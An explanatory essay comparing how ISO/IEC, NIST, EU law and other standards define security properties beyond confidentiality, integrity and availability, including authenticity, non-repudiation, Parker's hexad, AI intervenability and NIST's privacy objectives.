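# How standards should decide which security characteristics are critical for AI beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability

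## The three properties and what a standard uses them for

Information security is the practice of protecting information, and the systems that hold it, against theft, tampering and loss. Organisations that buy, sell or regulate these systems need to agree on what "protected" means, and they use standards to do so. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out definitions, requirements or tests that others can cite in contracts, audits or laws. For decades, most information security standards have described security in terms of three properties, confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad.

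AI systems hold information too, such as training data, users' prompts and model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output). But they also give advice, make decisions and sometimes take actions, and three properties of information may not cover everything that could go wrong when they do.

### What the three words mean

Other standards tend to borrow definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC, its sister body for electrical technology. Their overview document, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC 27000), defines information security as the "preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information".

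Confidentiality means that "information is not made available or disclosed to unauthorized individuals, entities, or processes". Someone who copies a developer's model weights without permission breaches it, even though the developer still has the originals and the service runs as before. Integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness". An attacker who adds false records to the training data damages it. Availability is the "property of being accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity". An attacker can take it away by overloading an AI service with junk requests so that paying customers cannot reach it, without exposing any secrets or altering any records.

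The final draft of the 2026 edition uses this wording, which is identical to the 2018 edition's. The 2014 edition included a note to the definition, still available in IADC Lexicon's *Information Security*, that authenticity and a few other properties "can also be involved". The 2026 draft has no such note.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security defines confidentiality and availability much as ISO does. Confidentiality is "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", and availability is "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". It defines integrity differently, as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and includes authenticity and non-repudiation (nobody can later deny having sent a message or approved a payment) under that term.

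The ISO definition describes a state that information is in, while the US one concerns a kind of change. If an annotator mislabels two thousand X-rays and nobody changes the file afterwards, the data lacks integrity from the first day under the ISO wording. Under the US wording, it is hard to find any loss of integrity, because nothing was modified. If an intruder instead breaks in and corrects the labels, that is clearly a breach under the US definition. Read literally, the ISO wording allows the same change to count as an improvement in integrity, though few auditors would accept that result.

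There is a smaller difference between the American texts. The statute refers to "improper" modification. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the US government, describes a loss of integrity as "unauthorized" modification or destruction in its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004). If an employee or program that is allowed to edit a record edits it badly, the change seems to be improper but not unauthorized.

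How integrity is defined matters little for a payroll database but a good deal for AI, because models can give false or harmful output when nobody has tampered with anything. People who define integrity as accuracy and completeness can call such output a loss of integrity and conclude that the triad already covers it, while people who define it as protection against improper modification will want a fourth term. Several of the later disputes stem from this difference.

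### Four jobs for a short list

A list of properties can look like a preamble. In practice a good part of the document hangs from it.

One use of the three properties is to define what counts as an incident. Under the U.S. Code, an event is an incident if it puts any of the three properties at risk, or is about to, and the law doesn't authorise it. This applies to information and to the systems that hold it. An actual or imminent violation of a law, a security policy or an acceptable use policy also counts. The same statute lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set rules on which incidents federal agencies must report, so the definition affects their reporting duties.

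The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (CEN/CLC) use only the first route in *Artificial intelligence*, their May 2026 draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. The draft defines an incident as one or more events that compromise or could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or its assets. An asset is anything worth protecting. The draft defines cybersecurity risk as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident. An event that affects none of the three properties is therefore left out of both the incident log and the risk assessment.

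A second job is rating impact, and FIPS 199 is the clearest case of it. For each kind of information, an agency asks how bad the loss of each property would be for its operations, its assets or individuals. The answer is low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one, which includes loss of life. NIST writes the result as a "security category", SC:

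SC information type = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

A system usually holds several kinds of information. Its rating for each property is the highest rating given to any kind of information it holds. NIST gives the example of a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation and holds both live sensor readings and some routine administrative information.

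| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | not applicable | high | high |
| Administrative information | low | low | low |
| Whole system, highest in each column | low | high | high |
| Whole system, after managers' review | moderate | high | high |

The last row is there because, in NIST's example, the plant's managers decide that an outsider who learned how the system works could do more damage than "low" suggests. Managers may use their judgement to raise a rating, but they may not write "not applicable" for a whole system, since every system has some internal information that needs protecting.

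The three ratings still have to become one. That step is in NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, and the highest rating governs again. If *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the system's three ratings, with low < moderate < high, then

overall level = max(*C*, *I*, *A*)

and the power plant is a high-impact system. NIST's reason for taking the maximum, when an average was also possible, is that the properties depend on one another: in most cases a compromise of one ultimately affects the others. An intruder who steals a password can go on to alter records or shut the service down.

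Adding a fourth rating to this formula could raise a system's overall level or leave it unchanged, but could never lower it. It would not change the power plant's level at this step, but it would matter for systems that seem harmless under the existing three properties. For example, a free chatbot that holds no private data and that users could easily do without for a day has low confidentiality and availability ratings, so its level depends entirely on how broadly one is willing to interpret integrity.

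NIST wrote FIPS 199 long before today's AI models, but two of its details bear on them. First, its ratings apply to information and not to running programs. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that a system's processing functions also need protection and could have their own categories, but it assumes, "in the interest of simplification", that the highest rating among the information types is adequate for the whole system. That assumption is easier to accept for software that stores and retrieves information than for software whose behaviour is the main concern. Second, although the scheme is strictly limited to three properties, agencies may develop and use additional security designators at their own discretion.

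The third use of the properties is to organise controls. ISO/IEC defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", which covers anything from a locked server room to a rule about passwords. Under FIPS 200, a system's overall level determines whether the agency starts from the low, moderate or high set of controls in NIST's catalogue, which it then tailors to its circumstances. NIST also lists seventeen areas that an agency must cover to protect the three properties. Some clearly belong to one property, as contingency planning does to availability. Others are harder to place, such as audit and accountability, which includes a requirement to trace each user's actions to that user. That requirement helps protect all three properties but is not the same as any of them. A standard can evidently require a control without first naming a property for it, which will be a recurring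 argument against adding properties.

Finally, a standard uses the properties to define what testers check. ISO/IEC defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that "specified requirements" are met, and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". An assessor therefore cannot fail a product for lacking some quality under attack unless someone has written down that the product should keep it. The draft from CEN/CLC has a clause on testing, with headings for confidentiality testing, resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. All but the first of these headings name attacks or methods rather than properties, but a tester who poisons a data set still needs to know which quality of the model was supposed to survive.

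### Characteristic, threat, control, harm

Proposals to extend the triad often mix four kinds of thing, which makes their lists hard to use. A hospital that trains a model to read scans can illustrate the differences between them.

The *characteristic*, or property, is the quality that ought to hold, here the integrity of the training scans. The *threat* is a possible cause of its loss, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data that a developer trains on. The *control* is what the hospital does about the threat, such as comparing the files with a signed copy before each training run. The *harm* is what happens to somebody if the control fails. For example, the model could miss a patient's tumour.

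A quick way to check whether a term names a security property is to put "loss of" in front of it. "Loss of integrity" describes a problem with the system. "Loss of data poisoning" would be an improvement, because data poisoning is an attack. "Loss of encryption" describes a broken control, and the property at stake is whatever the encryption protected, usually confidentiality. The check is rough, since "loss of life" also passes but is a harm. In such cases it helps to ask whether the thing lost belongs to the system or to a person the system affects.

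Threats and controls both have many-to-many relations with the properties. For example, accidental mislabelling and deliberate poisoning both threaten the integrity of training data, and restricting who can log in protects all three properties. This is a reason to keep the list of characteristics short and let the lists of threats and controls grow, since new attacks appear much more often than new characteristics worth protecting.

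Existing vocabulary doesn't always help. CEN/CLC defines a "confidentiality attack", a class that includes model theft, as one that compromises confidentiality, so the threat takes its name from the property. CEN/CLC also uses "control" more narrowly than ISO does. The European draft uses "measure" as the broad term for anything that prevents, detects, responds to, resolves or controls an attack. Controlling an attack means limiting its consequences over time.

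ISO/IEC and CEN/CLC differ more seriously over harm. ISO/IEC defines a consequence as an "outcome of an event affecting objectives", and explains security as helping an organisation to reach its own objectives. CEN/CLC takes its general definition of risk from the EU's AI Act, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and CEN/CLC is concerned with harm to safety, health and fundamental rights. A company that follows ISO/IEC's reasoning might rate a failure as minor when the people it affects would not. A characteristic is *critical* if its loss could cause unacceptable harm, so a standard should require people to specify and check it. Deciding which characteristics are critical therefore includes deciding to whom the harm would be unacceptable.

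### How a standards body decides

National standards bodies that belong to ISO or IEC develop international standards through technical committees, which write a draft, circulate it for comment, revise it and put it to a vote. The committees aim for consensus, which doesn't require unanimity but does require that no important party has a sustained objection. Reaching consensus takes much longer than getting a majority.

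ISO/IEC (2026) gives 3 July 2026 as the publication date of the latest edition of ISO/IEC 27000, eight years after the edition it replaces. Voting on the draft ran from 15 July to 7 October 2025, and voting on the final draft from 6 April to 1 June 2026. The revision changed the document from a vocabulary to an overview. IsecT's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026), a practitioner's critical notice, counts 65 definitions removed and 12 left. The 12 in the final draft include confidentiality, integrity and availability, with their wording unchanged, but not "attack" or "incident". CEN/CLC's draft from spring 2026 still takes its definitions of those two terms from the 2018 edition. Other standards can keep using a definition after its source has dropped it, which is one reason to be careful about adding a loosely worded one.

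In the United States the route is more open to outsiders. NIST published a draft of FIPS 199 for public comment in May 2003 (*Announcing Draft Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, 2003) and issued the final standard the following February. Under FIPS 200, NIST reviews its catalogue of controls at least once a year and puts proposed changes through public review "to build consensus for the changes", after which agencies have up to a year to comply. For a recent update of that catalogue, NIST let people comment on changes while its staff were still drafting them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch update security*. NIST can add a control fairly quickly, but the three properties are harder to change because Congress defined them in statute, and NIST cannot repeal those definitions.

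In Europe, the choice of characteristics can also have legal consequences. CEN/CLC wrote its draft at the request of the European Commission to support the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, and in May 2026 sent it to its national members for enquiry, the stage at which they comment. If the finished text is cited in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may then be able to neglect a quality that the committee left out and still appear to comply.

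A committee that takes up AI security therefore has to decide whether confidentiality, integrity and availability are enough for AI, on some fair reading of their definitions. If they are not, it also has to decide how to choose what to add.

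## How security and quality standards added authenticity, accountability and intervenability

Standards bodies were adding to confidentiality, integrity and availability long before they were concerned with AI. Authenticity, the quality of really coming from the claimed source, is the most useful addition to follow because four bodies have classified it in four different ways. The difference matters when, for example, someone poses as a company's regular supplier and asks its accounts department to send the next payment to a new bank account. The message is new rather than altered, nobody has read a secret, and every system is still running, so whether this is a security failure depends on whose definition the company uses.

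### Four places for authenticity

*Security Architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT Applications* (1991), a recommendation from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, treats authenticity separately from confidentiality and integrity. It lists five security services that computers of different makes can offer when they exchange messages: authentication, access control, data confidentiality, data integrity and non-repudiation. Its technical content matches that of the standard ISO 7498-2.

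ITU defines data integrity as the property that data "has not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner". Authentication of data origin checks that data comes from the claimed source, but ITU says it doesn't protect against modification or duplication. An engineer therefore needs both checks. The fraudster's message would pass an integrity check, because nobody altered it after the fraudster wrote it, but it would fail an origin check. If the real supplier sent a message and someone changed the account number on the way, the message would pass the origin check but fail the integrity check.

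Authenticity and integrity overlap more than the list suggests. Several of ITU's integrity services also detect data that an attacker inserts during an exchange. ITU adds that if two systems check identity at the start of a connection and integrity throughout, they can confirm the source of everything sent over it. Integrity plus one identity check then provides authenticity, which makes it easier to see why some people treat the two as one property.

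ITU also defines accountability as the property that lets people trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity, but it offers no service of that name. It offers no service for availability either, although its definition of availability is almost word for word the one ISO uses today. This may be because ITU dealt only with the path between systems and left measures inside organisations to others. ITU said it turned down privacy because the term concerns the rights of individuals and so "cannot be very precise". It advised people to avoid the term except as a motivation for requiring security.

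Congress included authenticity in its definition of integrity, in wording that GPO (2008) dates to a law of December 2002. A loss of authenticity counts towards the integrity rating, so a federal agency that received the fraudster's message could log an incident affecting integrity and would not need a fourth impact rating. But an agency that sees "integrity: high" cannot tell whether to worry more about altered records or forged senders, which call for different controls.

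ISO's treatment was the weakest. The old note on authenticity in ISO/IEC 27000 imposed no requirements, and the 2026 draft removed it. However, DQS, a certification body, tells its customers that the new edition brings "a broader definition of information security", with further emphasis on authenticity, accountability and non-repudiation.

The documents don't support this. The final draft that ISO/IEC (2026) put to its members keeps to the triad and defines none of the three words DQS mentions. The foreword to the published edition lists the main changes, and a broader definition is not one of them. DQS also describes an annex of shared terms, but the contents page lists no annex. A company that follows ISO/IEC 27000 can still treat the fraudster's message as a loss of integrity because "our supplier has changed banks" is inaccurate information, but it has to make that argument itself.

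European Union law names authenticity as a fourth security property, and Help Net Security's *A humble proposal* quotes the two main laws. NIS2, the general cybersecurity directive, defines the security of network and information systems as their ability to resist events that may compromise the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act for financial firms, lists the same four properties in its definition of an incident.

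The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out how financial firms classify incidents under DORA and which ones they must report as major. Its part on data losses, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 5*, has separate tests for authenticity and integrity. For authenticity, a firm considers whether the incident "has compromised the trustworthiness of the source of data". For integrity, it looks for a "non-authorised modification of data that has rendered it inaccurate or incomplete".

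That integrity test is narrower than the ISO definition or the American one, because it requires both an unauthorised change and a bad result. Neither a careless annotator who mislabels X-rays nor an intruder who corrects the labels meets it. The fraudster's message is also hard to fit under this test, because the fraudster modified no existing data, but it fits easily under the authenticity test. Authenticity therefore covers cases in DORA that integrity does not, partly because the Commission defined integrity so narrowly.

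| Which property has failed? | ITU | US law | ISO/IEC 27000 | DORA rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster sends a new payment request in a supplier's name | authentication of origin | integrity | integrity, if a false request counts as inaccurate information | authenticity |
| A fraudster alters a genuine request in transit | integrity | integrity | integrity | integrity |
| An authorised clerk mistypes the account number | none | integrity, if a mistake counts as "improper" | integrity | none |

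Under DORA, an event that affects a named property counts as an incident only if it also compromises the security of the firm's network and information systems. If a bank clerk is deceived by an email from an address that resembles a supplier's, the bank may have suffered a fraud but not an incident. There is a much stronger case for calling it an incident if the fraudster has taken over the supplier's login to the bank's own payment portal. Even then, the bank must compare the damage with the Commission's thresholds to determine whether the incident is major and must be reported.

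### Proof of who did it

Help Net Security's article describes a case like the one in the table's last row, but with dishonesty instead of an honest mistake. An employee of a fictitious retailer, who has legitimate access to the payments system, changes a supplier's bank details. The retailer pays the wrong account and has to pay again. The employee denies everything and blames the system, and neither the IT team nor outside investigators can prove otherwise.

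The author takes this as a reason to extend the triad to five properties by adding authenticity and non-repudiation. It supports adding non-repudiation more than authenticity, because the triad already covers the false bank details as a loss of integrity. The retailer also lacks proof afterwards, which none of the three properties obviously covers.

Accountability requires tracing an action to the person who took it, while non-repudiation requires evidence that holds up if that person denies it. If two clerks share a login, the log shows that somebody changed the details but not which clerk, so accountability is missing. If each clerk has a login but an administrator can edit the log, the retailer can trace the change to one account, but the account's owner can still say that the administrator forged the entry, so non-repudiation is missing. ITU's non-repudiation service provides this evidence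 for messages by giving the recipient proof of who sent the data, or the sender proof that it arrived.

A tester who has to decide whether a log is good enough can use the named property to work out which standard of proof to apply. This matters because a log that helps an engineer find a fault may be useless in a dispute with an employee. Where everybody agrees on what the log is for, a standard can arguably do without either word. NIST already requires agencies to trace users' actions without naming a property for it.

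The article is less reliable on what existing standards contain. Its author was not free to share the text of the ISO/IEC 27000 series and instead printed a chatbot's answers about it, which are not evidence of what the series contains. The article is more useful on PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard. The author says it mainly protects the confidentiality of card data, because criminals were stealing the data and had no interest in altering or deleting it. A standards body that starts from the losses its members suffer may end up with fewer properties than the usual three of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

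### Parker's six elements

Donn Parker, an American computer security researcher, thought the triad too simple and proposed a replacement in his book *Fighting Computer Crime* (1998). His list, which others named the Parkerian hexad, consists of confidentiality, possession or control, integrity, authenticity, availability and utility. He claimed that the elements are atomic, meaning that none can be broken down further, and that they do not overlap, because each refers to a different aspect of information. A single breach can still damage several elements.

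Possession is the least familiar of the six. Parker illustrates it with cases like that of a thief who steals a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN. The thief learns nothing while the envelope stays shut, but the owner still has good reason to worry.

A stolen disk with strong encryption is a modern version of the same case. Suppose the owner has a complete backup and the thief doesn't have the key. Under ISO's definitions, the information keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability, since no unauthorised person can read it and the owner's copy is accurate and ready to use. Parker would record a loss of possession. Supporters of the triad can reply that the theft makes a later loss of confidentiality more likely, because the key might leak or someone might break the encryption. CEN/CLC's definition of an incident already includes events that could compromise confidentiality.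 The reply seems right here to the extent that every harm the owner fears from the thief depends on someone eventually reading the disk, which would make the loss of possession an earlier stage of a loss of confidentiality.

It works better for information that was never secret. Someone who makes pirate copies of a commercial program discloses nothing confidential and alters nothing, and the seller's own copies work as before, yet the seller has lost control of something valuable. A security committee could reasonably leave that problem to copyright law, but not on the grounds that confidentiality covers it.

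Utility is harder to justify as a separate characteristic. In the usual example, an owner encrypts data and then loses the key, which leaves the data intact and secret but useless. Parker would call the data available but without utility. However, ISO defines availability as being "accessible and usable", and ITU's definition used the same two words seven years before Parker's book. Data that nobody can decrypt isn't usable, so under those definitions it isn't available.

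Parker also distinguished integrity from authenticity in an unusual way. For him, information has integrity if it is whole and unimpaired, even if it is wrong, and authenticity if it is genuine and true. ISO puts accuracy under integrity, so a committee that added Parker's authenticity to ISO's list would have two entries for false data. His authenticity is also probably not atomic, because genuineness and truth can occur separately. A forged invoice can state a debt that the customer really owes, and a genuine invoice can contain an arithmetical error. ITU's origin check tests only genuineness.

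No standards body seems to have published its reasons for passing over Parker's list, so the reasons have to be inferred. The most likely one is that his six elements avoid overlapping only if a committee adopts all six of his definitions. That would have meant redefining integrity and availability in every document that already used them. In return, the standards would have gained utility, which the existing definition of availability largely covers, and possession, which matters mostly as a warning sign. Authenticity did spread, but in the older sense of origin. Under DORA, authenticity depends on whether the source is trustworthy, so a forged document would fail the test even if its contents were true.

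Parker was right to want a list without overlaps, as some longer lists show. *Cyber Security Requirements for Platforms Enhancing AI Reproducibility* (Falade, 2023) uses a literature review by Michael Bitzer and colleagues that names 26 security properties, including possession, and seven "meta characteristics", including utility. The list defines accessibility and availability identically, so a tester who took it literally would have to test the same thing twice or invent a difference.

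### Security inside the software quality models

Software quality standards have added characteristics more freely. ISO/IEC 25010, a general quality model for software and computer systems, divides quality into characteristics such as reliability, security and maintainability, and divides each of those into sub-characteristics. A buyer writing a specification can use the list to check that nothing is missing.

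Adding a characteristic to a quality model obliges nobody to reach a particular level of it, whereas adding one to a legal definition of "incident" can create work for every firm the law covers. This probably explains much of why quality models have longer lists than incident definitions, though the EU accepted the extra work to include authenticity.

In the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, security has five sub-characteristics: confidentiality, integrity, non-repudiation, accountability and authenticity. The 2023 edition keeps all five and adds resistance, the ability to keep operating while a malicious actor attacks. Both editions put availability under reliability, with fault tolerance and recoverability, presumably because an outage makes a service equally useless to customers whether an attacker or a failed power supply caused it. The standard therefore splits the triad, which security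 people treat as a unit, between two characteristics.

ISO/IEC 25059 adapts this model to AI. In the first edition, ISO/IEC (2023) explains that AI systems need additional characteristics because they can replace human decision-making, work from noisy or incomplete data, give probabilistic results and adapt during operation. The standard modifies functional correctness, with a warning that machine learning models do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances. It also adds several sub-characteristics, three of which relate to security.

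Robustness is the degree to which a system maintains its level of correctness "under any circumstances". ISO/IEC includes adversarial inputs and external interference among those circumstances but places robustness under reliability. User controllability, which ISO/IEC places under usability, is the degree to which a user can "appropriately intervene" in the system's functioning in good time. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard". According to ISO/IEC, it is essential that people can observe the system's state and move the system from an unsafe state to a safe one.

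Intervenability is classed under security. ISO/IEC's explanatory clause on it gives no reason for this and does not mention security, whereas the clauses on robustness and user controllability each name a parent characteristic. Two other documents make the classification clear. ISO/IEC's guidance on evaluating AI systems, TS 25058 (2024), lists intervenability among the security elements, after authenticity. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, which circulates in Europe as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), has a table of the whole model that lists intervenability under security alongside the six entries from the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010.

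Other researchers define intervenability differently. In Falade's list, it means that people can effectively exercise their rights over their personal data, such as correction and erasure. German data protection authorities also count it among their privacy goals. A standard that uses the term has to choose one definition, because deleting a customer's address and halting a machine require quite different functions.

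Intervenability is oddly placed under security, since its definition reads like a safety requirement. ISO/IEC based the first edition of the model on the 2011 version of ISO/IEC 25010, whose product model had no characteristic called safety, so security may have been the closest fit. The 2023 version has a safety characteristic, with sub-characteristics such as "fail safe" and "hazard warning". The draft second edition adopts the 2023 structure, including safety, but keeps intervenability under security. CEN's summary of the main changes lists alignment with the 2023 models, a new model for AI services and a new entry for environmental sustainability, but no decision about intervenability. The committee may have chosen security deliberately or may just not have moved it.

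The draft's introduction lists confidentiality, compliance, authenticity, resistance and recoverability, among others, as examples of how the models capture cybersecurity. But the committee's own table puts recoverability under reliability, and the examples leave out intervenability, which the table puts under security.

National bodies voted on the draft from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. ISO (2023) still lists the 2023 edition as published and marks it for revision, and CEN's catalogue gives 18 July 2027 as the publication date for the new European edition. That leaves time to make the changes the draft needs. For example, the note under its new definition of "control" is about social sustainability and was evidently copied from the entry above.

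SC 27, which deals with information security, wrote ISO/IEC 27000. SC 42, which deals with AI, is responsible for ISO/IEC 25059. Both are subcommittees of the same joint technical committee of ISO and IEC. In 2026, SC 27 was publishing a definition of information security with three properties, while SC 42 was revising a model in which security has seven sub-characteristics that don't include availability. The two documents have different purposes, and neither is wrong, but a company that promises a customer "security as defined by ISO/IEC" leaves it unclear which properties it is promising.

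### What the placing means for a tester

A characteristic's place in the model influences who tests it and what they assume goes wrong. Security testers, safety engineers and usability testers could all test a stop button, but they would do it differently. Security testers assume an attacker wants the system to fail. Safety engineers usually start from faults, mistakes and bad luck, while usability testers watch ordinary people try to complete a task.

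| Quality | Parent in the draft for AI | A test that suits the parent |
|---|---|---|
| User controllability | interaction capability (formerly usability) | Can an ordinary user find the control and use it in time? |
| Fail safe | safety | Does the system reach a safe state when a component breaks? |
| Intervenability | security | Can the operator still stop the system while an attacker tries to prevent it? |
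| Robustness | reliability | Do results stay correct on unfamiliar or hostile inputs? |
| Resistance | security | Does the system keep operating during an attack? |

Suppose that the fictitious retailer lets an AI system check invoices and schedule payments. Intervenability requires that an operator who sees it going wrong can halt the payments before the money leaves. A tester could express this as a race:

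*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm)

For an intervention to prevent damage, three times must add up to less than the time until the damage is done. These are the time until the operator sees that something is wrong, the time the operator takes to decide, and the time the system takes to reach a safe state after the command. If the operator gets an alert after two minutes, decides in three and the system halts within one, the total is at most six minutes. That is soon enough to stop payments that leave ten minutes after the system schedules them.

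If ISO/IEC had placed intervenability under safety, a tester might measure those times in normal operation and with a few broken components, and pass the system. Under security, the tester has to measure them during an attack. An attacker who delays the alert by five minutes raises the total to eleven, which exceeds the ten-minute limit, and the money is lost even though the stop button works. That limit comes from the harm to be avoided, so the tester could not derive it from classifying the late alert as a loss of availability, though that classification would be fair.

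The choice of parent characteristic also has drawbacks. A buyer who orders tests of only the security column would get a test that attacks the stop function but no test of robustness, even though altering an input to fool a model is also an attack. Resistance only partly covers such attacks, because it concerns whether the system keeps operating. If somebody makes tiny changes to an X-ray so that a hospital's model misses a tumour, the system keeps operating but its output is wrong. Buyers of AI systems would do better to choose individual sub-characteristics than to rely on the headings.

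The phrase "under any circumstances" in the definition of robustness is another problem, because nobody can test every circumstance and ISO/IEC accepts that AI systems make errors even in ordinary ones. A specification has to name the inputs, the kinds of interference and the error rate that the buyer will tolerate. The definition of intervenability is easier to turn into a test because it already specifies a person, a deadline and a purpose.

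Security testers would also ask who is allowed to intervene. The retailer in Help Net Security's article pays out about £10 million a day and owes its suppliers 0.5% of an invoice's value for each day of delay, so a forged stop command could cost it up to £50,000 a day. The operator's control therefore depends on whether the system can tell a real operator from an impostor, and a standard that requires intervenability also needs to require authenticity for commands.

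## How NIST and German authorities derived separate objectives for privacy

Privacy specialists have to deal with people who break the rules, such as the fraudster with the false invoice and the clerk who changes a supplier's bank details, and also with organisations that harm people while following their own rules. NIST worked on the second problem from 2014 to 2017 and decided that the triad was not enough, so it left the triad unchanged and added three privacy objectives alongside it. NIST published its drafts and the comments it received, which makes its reasons much easier to trace than those for passing over Parker's list.

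### Harm without a security failure

*An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (Brooks, Garcia and colleagues, 2017), NIST's final report on the subject, uses smart meters as its main example. These meters record a household's electricity use in enough detail that the readings can show when people are at home and which appliances they are running. Some American communities opposed the meters, mostly because they worried about what the data could reveal, and less because they worried about whether the utilities could keep it secure.

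Suppose a utility runs its meters as planned, so that only authorised staff see the readings, the readings are correct and the system is always up. Confidentiality, integrity and availability all hold, but a householder may still feel watched and start to behave differently at home. An agency that looks only for unauthorised activity will find nothing wrong. Brooks and colleagues call this kind of harm a "byproduct" of processing that is planned and permitted. They point out that when authorised staff process the data, existing security guidance does not address a poor consent mechanism or which new uses of the data are acceptable. Security measures can also cause this kind of harm, as when an employer monitors its network for intruders and learns things about its staff that have nothing to do with security.

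One of their examples is people who have trouble boarding aircraft because of inaccurate records, but under the ISO wording an inaccurate record has already lost its integrity. The meter example is stronger because the readings are accurate.

A defender of the triad could dispute the meter example too. ISO's definition of confidentiality rules out disclosure to "unauthorized" people but doesn't specify who authorises them. If the householder does, a utility that reads the meter without the householder's agreement has breached confidentiality. This reading is possible, but it would make the definition hard to use, because a security team works from a list of permitted users, which doesn't show whether a customer agreed to the collection or understood it.

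NIST faced a similar choice over the word "threat". In *MITRE Comments on the Draft Privacy Engineering Objectives and Risk Model*, Shapiro and Snyder (2014) argued that many fields describe risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and impact, and that privacy should do the same unless there was a compelling reason not to. They were writing for MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. NIST eventually answered that "threat" could be stretched to cover what a system does on purpose, but that this would probably confuse people more than it helped them. It uses "problematic data action" instead, meaning an operation on personal information that causes a problem for individuals. With smart meters, the data action is collecting detailed readings and the problem is feeling watched.

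Shapiro and Snyder also disagreed with NIST about where privacy ends and security begins. NIST's 2014 draft covered the side effects of normal system behaviour and left malicious acts to security standards. In reply, they cited OkCupid, a dating website that introduced badly matched users to each other to see whether they would get on. They considered this arguably malicious because it was deliberate, but no security principle would have helped. Authorised activity can therefore harm people intentionally as well as by accident.

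### From a workshop to three objectives

NIST held its first public workshop in Maryland in April 2014, with 240 people attending in person and more than 100 online. Participants reported that lawyers and engineers had no common vocabulary for privacy and that organisations needed better tools for measuring whether their privacy practices worked. They liked the idea of objectives modelled on the triad but, according to the discussion draft that followed, offered "only minimal input on their composition" (NIST, 2014). NIST's staff therefore drew on existing theories of privacy, including people's interest in controlling their own information, freedom from intrusion, and the avoidance of surprises and of anything "creepy".

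Castelli (2014), in *NIST's draft privacy-engineering concepts avoid defining privacy*, reports that NIST staff deliberately left privacy undefined because, as the agency's privacy adviser Naomi Lefkovitz put it, "privacy can mean many things to many people". ITU had rejected the term "privacy" as too imprecise. NIST instead named qualities of a system that help to protect privacy, which people can agree on without agreeing on what privacy is.

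NIST's first list of privacy objectives, which it took to a second workshop in California that September, was predictability, manageability and confidentiality. NIST had copied the definition of confidentiality from its security catalogue. Shapiro and Snyder recommended acknowledging confidentiality but not making it a privacy objective "in its own right". They also asked whose assumptions predictability was supposed to protect, since the draft didn't specify.

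The following May, NIST published a fuller draft, Garcia, Lefkovitz and Lightman's *Privacy Risk Management for Federal Information Systems* (2015). It replaced confidentiality with disassociability and named "individuals, owners, and operators" in its definition of predictability. Both changes match what Shapiro and Snyder had asked for, but NIST credits workshop discussions and public comments in general, so we can only guess whether Shapiro and Snyder influenced the draft. The reason for replacing confidentiality is clearer. Confidentiality keeps unauthorised people out, but NIST had set out to address exposure to authorised people, which disassociability covers.

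NIST did not adopt all of their suggestions. They proposed proportionality as an objective, meaning that a system's benefits should be in proportion to its privacy risks, and wanted to replace manageability with a broader "data stewardship" that included ethics. NIST did not intend its objectives to be new statements of policy, which may explain why it adopted neither idea. People decide whether more efficient electricity supply is worth some intrusion when they decide whether to build the system at all, and engineers cannot settle that question through the design of a meter.

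NIST also changed how it described harm. According to Shapiro and Snyder, people at the September workshop reacted strongly to the draft's definitions of harm, partly because companies feared new regulation. The 2017 report instead refers to "privacy problems", a term NIST chose so that engineers and privacy specialists could discuss them more dispassionately.

In 2015 NIST asked reviewers whether systems should have any properties that the three objectives did not cover. More than 40 organisations and individuals sent comments on the draft. RILA's *Comments on Privacy Risk Management for Federal Information*, a joint letter from trade associations, expressed "strong concerns" about the draft's direction. The final report of January 2017 kept the objectives but was otherwise more modest than the draft, which had offered a risk management framework with an equation for privacy risk. In the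 final report, NIST describes risk in terms of likelihood and impact and presents the report as an introduction meant to encourage further discussion.

### What the objectives give an engineer

US agencies already had the Fair Information Practice Principles for privacy, first set out in a 1973 government report. They include transparency, accountability and minimisation, and NIST wanted to supplement them rather than replace them. The principles are hard to use alone because they are "value statements rather than recipes", a phrase Brooks and colleagues quote from MITRE. Two teams that both believe in minimisation can build very different systems. An engineer can do more with a requirement to avoid collecting a particular set of data that may cause problems for people, as long as the system works without it.

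*Predictability* means "enabling of reliable assumptions by individuals, owners, and operators" about personal information and how a system processes it. Customers don't have to know the technical details, but what happens to their data should not surprise them. The definition also suggests testing whether customers have read and understood a company's privacy notice, which is a better test than the usual check that the company has posted one.

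*Manageability* is the capability for "granular administration" of personal information, including changing it, deleting it and disclosing only part of it. NIST does not say who should have this capability. In a fraud detection system, letting suspects edit their own records would be a mistake, but someone must be able to correct an error in an individual record.

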